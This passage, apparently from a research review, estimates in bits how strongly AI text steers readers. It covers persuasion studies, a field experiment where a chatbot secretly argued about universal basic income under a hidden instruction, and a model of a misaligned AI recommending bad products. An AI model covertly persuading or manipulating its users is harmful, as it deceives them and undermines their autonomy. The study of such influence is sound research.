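How much an AI's text can steer action therefore depends heavily on what readers are willing to do with it. Someone copying a password has agreed to reproduce the text, while a voter may be looking for reasons to reject it. Persuasion experiments mostly measure influence over people who resist, so their results are a poor guide to the most influence text can have.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of willingness, because a vote, a fund and a puzzle are very different decisions. A direct test would give everyone the same two options and recommendation, but randomly vary whether the AI offers the recommendation unprompted or only when asked.

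Readers willing to follow an AI's advice can still limit its influence by checking what it gives them. If a question has only one right answer, and the reader can recognize it and rejects every wrong one, the AI can only supply that answer or have no effect. Its influence is then at most one bit, however long the text. Testing a program limits the AI in a similar way, but the AI can still choose among all the programs that pass. A random password has no correct answer to check it against, so a careful reader would have to generate one without the AI.

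People check advice more when they have a reason to. In their third study, of 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered half the participants 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. If they still accepted 92.7% of right advice, and everyone who rejected wrong advice solved the puzzle, the information would fall from 0.44 bits to 0.23.

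*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Giving them access to an AI whose advice was usually wrong made them more confident and almost stopped them from declining. When they were paid for correct answers, they asked the AI less, but declined only somewhat more often.

Making an AI's reasoning easier to see may not help people check its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants accepted correct advice more often with a richer version of the interface (77.4% of cases, up from 67.8%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The quality of an explanation can still matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came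 with a bad justification.

Another approach is to vary the kind of help people get. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, trained software to choose among four kinds of help, such as a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. The choice depended on how certain the AI was and how much each person enjoyed thinking. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who got help the software chose to maximize accuracy made better decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation.

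People also adjust to an adviser's record if they can find out what it is. Jones and colleagues had people answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

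An AI that misuses its readers' trust will therefore probably lose much of its influence if they soon see the results. But people often ask for advice on decisions such as a career change or a long-term investment, where they may not find out for years whether the advice was good and may never learn what would have happened if they had ignored it.

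## Follow-up surveys and a field experiment in ordinary use

Most experiments on AI persuasion record an opinion or a decision within minutes of a conversation. A few research teams have surveyed participants again weeks or months later. One team has also given people an AI assistant for everyday use and tested whether a hidden instruction changed their opinions over eight weeks.

### How quickly effects fade

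In the Levers study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with participants who had talked with GPT-4o about politics a month earlier. They found that 36% of the immediate effect of the first conversation remained, and 42% of the immediate effect of the second. Roughly a third of the effect of Lin and colleagues' election chats also remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that study.

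Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited much longer to follow up. In September 2026, they asked all 4,055 people from their three studies of policy opinions to rate the same policies again. Of these, 2,782 did, typically 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), indistinguishable from zero. The team didn't preregister this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

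In a pilot for the main experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) surveyed the same people repeatedly to measure how persuasion fades. They paid participants to discuss social media with an AI assistant. For a random half, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD at first, 0.10 SD after three weeks, and 0.06 to 0.08 SD between five and eight weeks. At nine weeks, the effect was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

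The number of bits grows with the square of the effect, so it shrinks much faster than the effect does. The table's figures depend on the assumption that people's ratings varied as much at follow-up as at first. None of these researchers reported results in bits, so all figures in bits in this section are conversions.

| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Effect left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
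| British politics, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 13% to 18% |
| Election candidates | 1 month | about 33% | about 11% |
| Social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 34% |
| Social media | 9 weeks | 16% | 2% |
| British policies, newer models | 5 to 10 months | 15% | 2% |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's effect in the last row fell from about 0.05 bits to 0.001. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.00005 to 0.003 bits.

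Effects probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 0.01% would be left after 10 months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found about 15%. This comparison combines studies that used different models and issues. The social media pilot also suggests this pattern, although each of its estimates has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD.

For eight weeks after the pilot, people who had talked to the one-sided assistant were about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. But their overall judgment of whether social media does more good than harm had returned to normal by the fifth week. They may have remembered a claim about the evidence after losing the opinion it was meant to support.

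The long follow-up also makes it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers. Someone who moved a slider out of politeness would have little reason to do so again 10 months later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had thought the AI's effects might fade faster than a human's, because its long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. They found no sign of this, though the human persuaders' remaining effect was too uncertain for a precise comparison.

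### Actions can outlast opinions

The effect on donations also faded when people decided again. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants another £1 bonus and asked how much of it they wanted to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2p to 5.0p), compared with 14.7p more the first time.

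However, the charity still had the money from the first donation. A signature also stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, and a vote counts even if the voter regrets it the next day. If the outcome is the act itself, later changes of opinion don't reduce the number of bits, so the figure for the second petition study remains at least 0.028 bits.

An AI steering someone toward a single act would therefore only need its influence to last until the person acted. Suppose a conversation shifts support for a candidate by 10 points, and a third of the shift remains after a month. A conversation the day before the election would convey about nine times as many bits about the vote as one a month earlier. This advantage disappears for decisions that people can reverse. Someone who agrees to a monthly donation can cancel it, so later payments depend on whether they still want to give.

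Even a permanent effect can become harder to detect. The AI increased the first donation by 21.3p, so that donation carried about 0.05 bits of information about whether the person had talked to the AI. If the second donation varied as much as the first and was unrelated to it, the total of the two would carry only about half as much information. The charity would still have the extra 21p, but random variation in later giving would partly hide it.

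### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could change its users' political opinions by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. They built an assistant with web search, voice chat and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. In August 2026, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three arms:

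- **Hidden arguments:** 1,422 people used an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- **Control:** 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- **One open conversation:** 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

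The secret instruction allowed the assistant to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only after the conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. Participants could talk about whatever they liked and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In every arm, 81% of participants answered the final survey.

| Result | Hidden arguments | One open conversation |
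|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the AI's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Bits | 0.0002 | 0.023 |
| Bits if earlier opinions are known | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The values in bits are calculated assuming an even mix of each treatment and its control. The last row also uses the published standard errors, which imply that final opinions had a standard deviation of a little under 0.5 among people with the same earlier answers.

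The effect of the hidden arguments was barely significant in the team's preregistered one-sided test, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD. Correcting for sampling error lowers the estimate to 0.00015 bits. Even at the top of the interval it would be 0.0009 bits, about a twenty-fifth of the figure for the open conversation. No weekly survey showed a significant effect, and there was no sign of one building up.

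### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

In the hidden-argument arm, 40% of people never saw the arguments because UBI never came up in their conversations. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations in that arm. After five weeks, only a third of people had encountered the subject. The team then added a daily economics story and suggested topics about money in all three arms, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

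To estimate the effect on people who did get the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who got it. The secret instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey, so

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The method assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never got the argument.

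This estimate separates two reasons why the open conversation carried about 110 times as many bits overall as the hidden arguments. If low exposure were the only reason, the hidden arguments would have had about half the effect of the open conversation and a quarter of the bits. So exposure accounts for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of about 28 applies even among people who got the argument.

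Brevity probably explains some of it. Sentences mentioning UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation when the aim was hidden, compared with 212 when it was open. The hidden arguments were also asides in discussions of something else. In the social media pilot, where people had to discuss the topic itself, the assistant's hidden instruction had an effect of 0.17 SD, so hiding the aim doesn't by itself make an argument ineffective.

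Fading may explain some of the rest. The effect of being in the hidden-argument arm was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation suited to a mention of UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the week before it. The team devised this analysis after seeing the results, and people who talk about the economy every day may change their minds more or less easily than others. But the pattern fits an effect that starts small and fades within days.

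To test whether more mentions would have increased the effect, the team replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment and predicted how often the instruction would have produced an argument about UBI. The third of people with the highest predictions later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but the effect on them was no larger. The test is rather weak, because its confidence interval includes increases in the effect of up to 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is more than the entire average effect.

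Although the instruction was restrained, people were more likely than those in the control arm to think that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it was biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD each). They sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, but the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay, so the experiment doesn't show how many users a company would lose.

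### Attention and the channel

A survey experiment measures the effect of a conversation on people who are already having it. In ordinary life, people also have to start the conversation and keep reading, and either may be unlikely. If only one person in ten had taken part in the field experiment's open conversation and the rest had ignored the chatbot, the average effect across everyone would have been 0.036 SD, almost the same as that of the hidden arguments.

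The number of bits then depends on whether the observer knows who had the conversation. If a share q of people have it and its effect on them is d standard deviations, an observer who can't tell them apart from the others gets

I ≈ q²d² / (8 ln 2)

on average per person, while one who can tell them apart gets

I ≈ qd² / (8 ln 2)

With q at 10% and d at 0.36, these come to 0.0002 and 0.002 bits. The first figure is lower because the opinions of the nine people who weren't listening add noise.

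Whether an estimate of the channel should include the chance that people read the text depends on its purpose. To measure a chatbot's current influence on its users, researchers should include everyone who could have talked to it, whether or not they did. To measure what text can do to someone reading it, they should count only readers. A safety team that wants to limit an AI's influence needs both figures, because an employee who must read the AI's reports can't ignore them the way a member of the public can.

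Attention also depends on the AI's own choices. The chatbot in the field experiment raised UBI in 3.4% of conversations because it was instructed to wait for a natural opening. A chatbot that raised UBI in every conversation would have reached nearly everyone at first, though users might have tired of it. To estimate how people would react to such bluntness, Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to 437 real messages. A separate AI trained to predict people's preferences rated these replies 0.41 SD lower than the restrained ones. This is only a prediction, but it is consistent with participants' own reaction to the milder version.

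### What the field result says about the maximum

One reading of the field experiment is that surveys greatly overstate AI's influence in the world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it is easier for AI to persuade people than to get their attention. Tadepalli similarly argues that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen." Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results, noting that it is hard to get people to have a 14-minute political conversation without paying them.

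Usage data suggest that people seldom discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that in late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. On the researchers' own platform, only 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, which were a few weeks away. The cost of reaching voters also limits AI's advantage over traditional campaigning. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

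The other reading is that testing one restrained instruction on one issue reveals little about the most an AI could do. Velez and colleagues list several features of the study that could have reduced the effect. The instruction was deliberately cautious, and they changed only the prompt instead of training the model to persuade. Participants had used the assistant for just four weeks beforehand, and they knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

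Other features of the experiment could have inflated the effect. Few Americans have firm opinions on UBI, the topic comes up easily in conversations about money, and the researchers paid people to keep talking. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a major election.

The experiment is good evidence that quietly changing a chatbot's prompt would move opinion on a chosen political issue only slightly, but it is weak evidence about how much text can steer people, because the best strategy need not be subtle or concern UBI. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), whose full title adds that they probably don't in the world, defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention and building relationships. On that definition, failing to get people's attention is a failure of persuasion, and a better persuader might overcome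 it.

The experiment also measured an outcome chosen in advance. People in the hidden-argument arm had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned UBI in only about two of them. In the rest, it could have influenced other decisions. Suppose one conversation in ten involved a choice between two options, and a randomly chosen recommendation had as much influence as in the experiment on investment funds, 0.23 bits. Over eight weeks, the assistant would convey about 1.5 bits per person, thousands of times the measured effect on UBI. Most of those decisions might be unimportant, such as which hotel to book, and a company or an AI with a particular political aim would gain nothing from them.

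### When repeated conversations add up

The 1.5-bit figure comes from adding the bits from several conversations. Adding them is valid if the AI chooses each recommendation independently, each decision depends only on its own recommendation, and the researchers record every decision.

The calculation is different when many conversations concern the same opinion. Here the effects may add up, and the bits follow from the total effect. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by 10 points in the same direction, and 40% of whatever has built up is left a month later. Just after each conversation, the total shift is

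10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

It reaches 15.6 points by the third conversation and barely grows after that. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the information almost triples, from 0.029 bits after the first conversation to about 0.08 in the long run.

The real total could be higher or lower. Effects seem to fade more slowly after the first few weeks, which would let more of them build up. But a person who has already heard the best arguments may learn little from the next conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that future studies should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The field experiment barely tested repetition, since people in the hidden-argument arm averaged 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

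A later conversation can also erase information about an earlier one. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of an AI that had argued for a theory. If an AI argues for a claim in one conversation and against it in the next, the person's final belief mostly reflects the second. An observer who recorded the belief after each conversation could learn something about both. But if the only outcome is one yes-or-no vote at the end, the AI can convey at most one bit about that vote, even after a thousand conversations.

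During a campaign of repeated persuasion, people may also hear the other side from friends, news reports and other chatbots between conversations. Follow-up surveys capture some of this because participants go back to their ordinary lives, but nobody has measured how much of the fading of the effect is due to forgetting and how much to hearing opposing arguments.

### When readers come to trust the AI

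Each conversation with an AI can also change how a person responds to the same words in the next one. Measurements of how strongly text influences first-time users may therefore not apply to regular users.

*Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the AI had access to their earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and for the third, it had no information about them. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the AI and to rate it as more competent and useful. They also became more willing to take its advice, by about 0.08 SD per day.

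Personalization wasn't the main reason for the change. On the first day, people with a personalized AI were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Those whose AI had the questionnaire summary caught up somewhat over the following days. People in every group revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the increase was fastest with the AI that remembered previous conversations. An AI can therefore learn more about its users through repeated contact, which could help it choose its messages.

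The results are only suggestive about the channel, because participants reported their own willingness to take advice and the researchers didn't randomize what the AI recommended. Everyone had five conversations, so there was no comparison group for judging whether the ratings would have risen anyway. The researchers also excluded about a tenth of the people who started, for missing a day, and those people may have liked the AI less.

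Velez and colleagues saw a similar rise in trust during the four weeks before their experiment, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The hidden arguments then had an effect of 0.060 SD on people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD on those who didn't. The difference would be about eightfold in bits, but it could easily be due to chance.

### When readers become suspicious

A randomized experiment provides stronger evidence that suspicion weakens the channel. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI that tried to change their political opinions. A random group first read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), which is a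 loss of about 73% in bits.

The true percentage reduction in persuasion may be even larger. The AI usually argued against people's initial opinions, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people are asked again. If opinions moved by 8 points without the warning and 4 with it, but 2 points of each change would have happened anyway, the warning cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, which is a reduction of two thirds rather than half. Some participants may also have guessed from the warning which result the researchers wanted, and resisted for that reason.

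Telling people which side the AI would argue worked no better than the general warning. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval −2.4 to 0.7). People therefore seem to have become more careful in this conversation without losing trust in AI in general.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a smaller effect from a warning about political bias in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They asked ChatGPT to correct mistaken beliefs about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and told it to stay truthful. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28% (interval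 16% to 40%), or by about half when measured in bits. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

Participants who saw the strongest warning still paid attention, writing more and arguing back more than the control group. The longer arguments gave the AI more chances to reply, but its replies weren't enough to make up for the lost trust.

Orchinik and Rand's AI was instructed to persuade people, so the warning was accurate, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's AI was truthfully correcting mistakes, so the warning made people less likely to accept good information. In both experiments, the same sentences could have had less effect on a warned reader than on an unwarned one.

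A warning can also reduce the number of later conversations. The strongest warning about bias made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 SD, and lowered their trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD. In the field experiment, the hidden arguments made people suspicious even without a warning. An AI that pushes too hard for one opinion may therefore have less influence on people's opinions later.

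## From one reader to a population, and from bits to consequences

The experiments estimate how strongly an AI's text influences one reader, but a deployed system writes to millions of people. Multiplying the figure for one reader by the number of readers gives the right total only in special cases, and even a correct total doesn't measure how much the outcome matters. The figures in bits in this section are calculated from assumed or published effects, except those with a named source.

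### A million voters

Suppose each of a million voters is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, and an AI's messages can raise or lower that chance by one percentage point, a gap of two points. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, Harris's share differed by 3.1 points between the two chats, so the AI would need to have such a chat with about two-thirds of all voters to produce that gap.

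If the AI writes to each voter separately and picks a side for each one at random, each vote carries about 0.0003 bits. If voters also decide independently, their votes together carry about 290 bits.

Now suppose the AI can only broadcast one message to everybody, and the outcome is the candidate's share of the vote. Chance differences between voters mostly cancel out in a group this large. The standard deviation of the share is

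√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points. The AI can move the share across a range of two points, which is 40 times as wide. If it can also write weaker messages with any effect in between, the result can distinguish about ten different levels, and the capacity is about 3.3 bits. Thangaraj, Kramer and Böcherer (2015), in *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels*, derive an upper limit for channels of this kind, which comes to 3.4 bits here. With a single reader, messages between the two extremes add almost nothing, but with a million readers they raise the capacity from one bit to more than three.

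A scandal or a recession can also move many voters at once, and averaging over a million people doesn't remove a shock they all share. If such shocks have a standard deviation of one point, the broadcast's capacity falls to about half a bit. The AI's best strategy is then to use only its two strongest messages, each half the time. According to *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019), this is true whenever the largest effect is less than about 1.67 standard deviations of the noise.

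A realistic shock may be larger than one point. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* found that polls for the same election share an error of about two points on average. If election forecasts miss by that much and the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2.5 points, and the broadcast's capacity is only 0.11 bits.

| Outcome | Shared shock | Bits |
|---|---|---|
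| Every vote, with a separate message to each voter | None | 290 |
| Vote share after one broadcast | None | 3.3 |
| Vote share after one broadcast | 1 point | 0.49 |
| Winner of an even race | None | 1 |
| Winner of an even race | 1 point | 0.37 |
| Winner when one side expects 53% | 1 point | 0.01 |

The right row depends on the question. The separate votes show how far individual choices depend on what an AI wrote, but only the winner matters for who governs. In an even race with a shared shock of one point, the broadcast would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 16% to 84%, although it changes each voter's probability of supporting that candidate by only two points. If one side already expects 53% of the vote, the same broadcast would hardly change either side's chance of winning.

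The number of bits also grows at different rates across the rows as the number of voters increases. With 100 million voters, the separate messages would carry 29,000 bits and the broadcast without a shock 6.6 bits, but the broadcast with a shock would still carry 0.49. In the million-voter example, a shared shock would remove at most about four bits from the separate messages, because an observer can compare voters who were exposed to the same news but got different messages.

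A persuasion experiment makes the same comparison, so it can't measure the size of the shared shocks. People in both arms hear the same news, and its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other. To estimate the bits in an election result, researchers would have to combine the treatment effect with forecast errors from many past elections.

They would also need to know how many voters the AI reaches. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, so winning 10,000 extra votes out of a million would cost between $480,000 and $740,000, compared with $1 million by traditional methods. But they also found traditional campaigning much easier to scale up. The cost estimate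 comes from experiments with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were about as persuasive as videos, and newer models might be more persuasive.

An AI's conversations may also replace other attempts at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that researchers need to know how often this happens before they can use the effect of one conversation to estimate the effect on society. If a rival's AI has the same influence and picks its side by a coin toss, the expected vote share is 48%, 50% or 52%, and it reveals the first AI's choice only when the two agree. Even with no other noise, the vote share would then carry half a bit about a choice between two equally likely messages, instead of one bit.

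### When readers talk to each other

The total of 290 bits assumes that a message to one voter doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption, which *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) defines as the condition that treating one person doesn't affect the potential outcomes of others. It is reasonable for most AI persuasion experiments, whose participants are strangers recruited online, but much less so for a chatbot that talks to whole families and workplaces.

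Facebook's experiment on the day of the 2012 US presidential election shows how much comparing individuals can miss. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million users to public voting records. Some users saw a banner with a reminder to vote and a button to tell friends they had voted. Some could also see posts about friends who had used the banner. Getting both treatments raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44).

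Each close friend assigned to see the banner raised a person's turnout by a further 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends on average. The researchers estimate that the messages brought 90,000 people to the polls directly and another 180,000 through their friends.

Facebook assigned 98% of users to the banner, so even people who didn't get it usually had friends who did. The friends' influence was therefore present in both groups and mostly canceled out of the direct comparison. If the direct effect and the friends' influence are additive, showing the messages to everyone instead of no one would raise turnout by about 0.74 percentage points. That is three times the direct effect, or almost ten times when measured in bits per person.

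*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) explains that when one person's treatment can affect other people's outcomes, an ordinary experiment estimates the average effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays as it was in that experiment. The experiment doesn't estimate the difference between treating everybody and treating nobody, which is what matters when a company changes a chatbot for all of its users.

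Influence doesn't always spread this way. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* found in an experiment that information in favor of government investment shifted the opinions of people who saw it, but found no clear sign that people changed their views when more of their friends had seen it.

Conversation can also reduce the number of separate outcomes. Suppose the million voters are couples who always vote the same way, and a message shifts their vote only if both partners get it. The AI then has half a million decisions to influence, and the total falls from 290 bits to about 145. For a broadcast, voting in groups makes the vote share noisier. If people voted in 10,000 blocs of 100, chance would move the vote share by about 0.5 points instead of 0.05, and the capacity would fall from 3.3 bits to a little over 0.9.

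Researchers can measure these effects by randomizing whole groups. They could give one version of a chatbot to everyone in some towns and another version to everyone in others, then compare the towns' averages. Treating only some people in each town would also show how much they affected their untreated neighbors. But the experiment's precision would depend mostly on the number of towns, not the number of people.

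### Bits and stakes

Capacity measures how many outcomes a sender can select among, regardless of their importance. A company's decision whether to launch a dangerous product and an employee's choice between "Hi" and "Hello" in an email each carry at most one bit.

For a single important decision, the change in probability is more useful than the number of bits. Suppose a launch would kill 1,000 people, and its probability is 49% after one message from an AI and 51% after another. Sending the second message instead of the first adds 20 expected deaths, although the choice between them carries only 0.0003 bits. Doubling the gap in probability would double the expected deaths but quadruple the bits, so multiplying bits by stakes would not measure the expected harm correctly. Capacity also describes reliable transmission over many uses, and the company decides on this launch only once.

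Mutual information can even be zero while an AI does harm. An AI that always argues for the launch conveys nothing through its choice of message, because that choice never varies. Its capacity may still be high, because it could have argued against the launch, but capacity doesn't show which side it will take. A theory of consequences therefore has to include the goals of the sender, the reader, or both.

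### Readers who know what the sender is doing

Bayesian persuasion, a theory introduced by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow in 2011, does this by giving the sender and the reader separate interests. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal. The reader knows this rule, updates their beliefs correctly after each message and then does what is best for themselves.

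Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, connect this theory to channel capacity. In their example, a firm wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Half of the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. The firm's best rule is to recommend every good project and one bad project in seven. Investors know that 7/8 of the recommended projects are good, so they approve all of the recommended projects, which make up 57.1% of the total.

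If the firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects, it has half a bit per project. If it discussed half of the projects and ignored the others, 28.6% of all projects would be approved. Sending one recommendation for each pair would raise that to 33.3%. Combining many projects in one long code could bring it close to 51.9%, but no higher.

The general limit is

V(μ, c) = max Σ λₘ u(νₘ)

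subject to Σ λₘ νₘ = μ and H(μ) − Σ λₘ H(νₘ) ≤ c

μ is the reader's initial belief, νₘ is their belief after message m, and λₘ is how often they get that message. u is the sender's payoff at each belief, and c is the channel's capacity per problem. The first condition requires the beliefs after the messages to average to the initial belief. The second limits the uncertainty the messages can remove to the channel's capacity.

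Le Treust and Tomala prove that no sender can beat this limit, and that a sender can get arbitrarily close to it given enough independent problems of the same kind. With almost no capacity, the sender gains almost nothing from persuasion. More capacity helps only until the sender can use its best rule. For the firm, that takes about 0.69 bits per project, and capacity beyond that wouldn't get it any more approvals.

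The capacity c in this theorem describes the channel between what the sender writes and what the reader receives. Persuasion experiments measure how the message affects what the reader does, so their results can't simply replace c in the formula. A long chat has ample capacity to convey a yes-or-no fact. In this theory, the sender is limited because the reader knows the sender's motives and discounts its claims accordingly.

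Real readers don't seem to discount a sender's messages enough. If readers correctly understand how the sender chooses what to say, individual messages can still mislead them, but their belief in a false claim can't rise on average. Most of the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments were probably false, yet average belief in them rose when standard GPT-4o argued for them. Participants hadn't been told that the AI might invent evidence, so this result doesn't show how they would respond if they knew its strategy.

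To use the theorem, researchers would have to tell participants how the AI chooses what to say. Orchinik and Rand's warning that an AI might present only one side partly does this. Researchers would also need to measure each person's initial belief, how sure they must be before acting, and how accurately they take in the text. If the share of people who act then exceeded the theoretical maximum, that would show that readers are easier to persuade than the theory assumes.

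The theory also gives a surprising result for readers who share their messages. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) considers a company that needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients think the software has a one-in-three chance of being good, and each adopts it if that chance reaches one half. If the software is good, the company recommends it to everyone. If it is bad, the company usually recommends it to five clients, picked at random, and tells the other four to reject it.

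When the clients don't talk to each other, this plan succeeds with probability 14/15. If everyone sees everyone else's message, the four rejections expose the company, and its best plan succeeds with probability only 2/3. But more communication doesn't always protect the clients. If eight of them share messages in pairs, the company's best plan succeeds with probability 8/9. Adding links until all nine form a circle, in which each sees both neighbors' messages, raises that back to 14/15. The company can exploit the circle because it knows exactly who talks to whom. An experiment would therefore have to record who shares messages with whom, as well as whether enough people acted to reach the threshold.

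### What a reader can learn from a misaligned AI

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much useful information an AI might still provide when its aims differ from its reader's. In their model, the reader guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI knows the answers but wants the reader to guess "yes" as often as possible.

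Suppose a reader must judge whether each of ten products is good, and each has a 30% chance of being good, independently of the others. Without help, the reader rejects them all and judges seven correctly on average. The AI's best plan is to recommend every good product and just enough bad ones that half of its recommendations are good. On average, it recommends six products, and the reader buys them all. The reader is then correct about three of those six and all four of the others, so the average is still seven.

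The recommendations determine every purchase, so they carry 0.97 bits per product about what the reader does. This strong channel from text to action has raised the AI's sales from zero to six without changing the reader's score.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that the reader never gains when the facts are independent. If the facts are related, the reader may gain, because advice about one question can reveal something about another. For n questions and a score of R₀ without help, the reader's score when the AI follows its best plan is at most

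(n + R₀) / 2

The reader's score with the AI's help is never more than 1.5 times the score without it. The proof uses two facts to limit the reader's score. Each extra "yes" the AI obtains on a question whose answer is "no" lowers the reader's score by one point. The AI can always obtain a certain number of "yes" guesses by showing the reader the true set of answers next to a randomly drawn one, without revealing which is which. Yachbes and Tardos also found a case with six questions in which the reader's score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the maximum is between 1.26 and 1.5.

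These results assume a single AI, a reader who knows its plan, and mistakes that are all equally bad. Such a reader can't do worse on average with the AI than without it, since they could always ignore it. But people in Shaw and Nave's experiment did worse with the assistant than without it when it was set to give wrong answers.

To test this limit, researchers would need to measure how people score without help and how the facts are related. They would then instruct an AI to pursue a different aim, tell participants exactly how it chooses its advice, and measure their scores again. Recording only how often people follow the advice wouldn't be enough, because people in the ten-product example follow all of it and gain nothing.

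### Measuring power by goals

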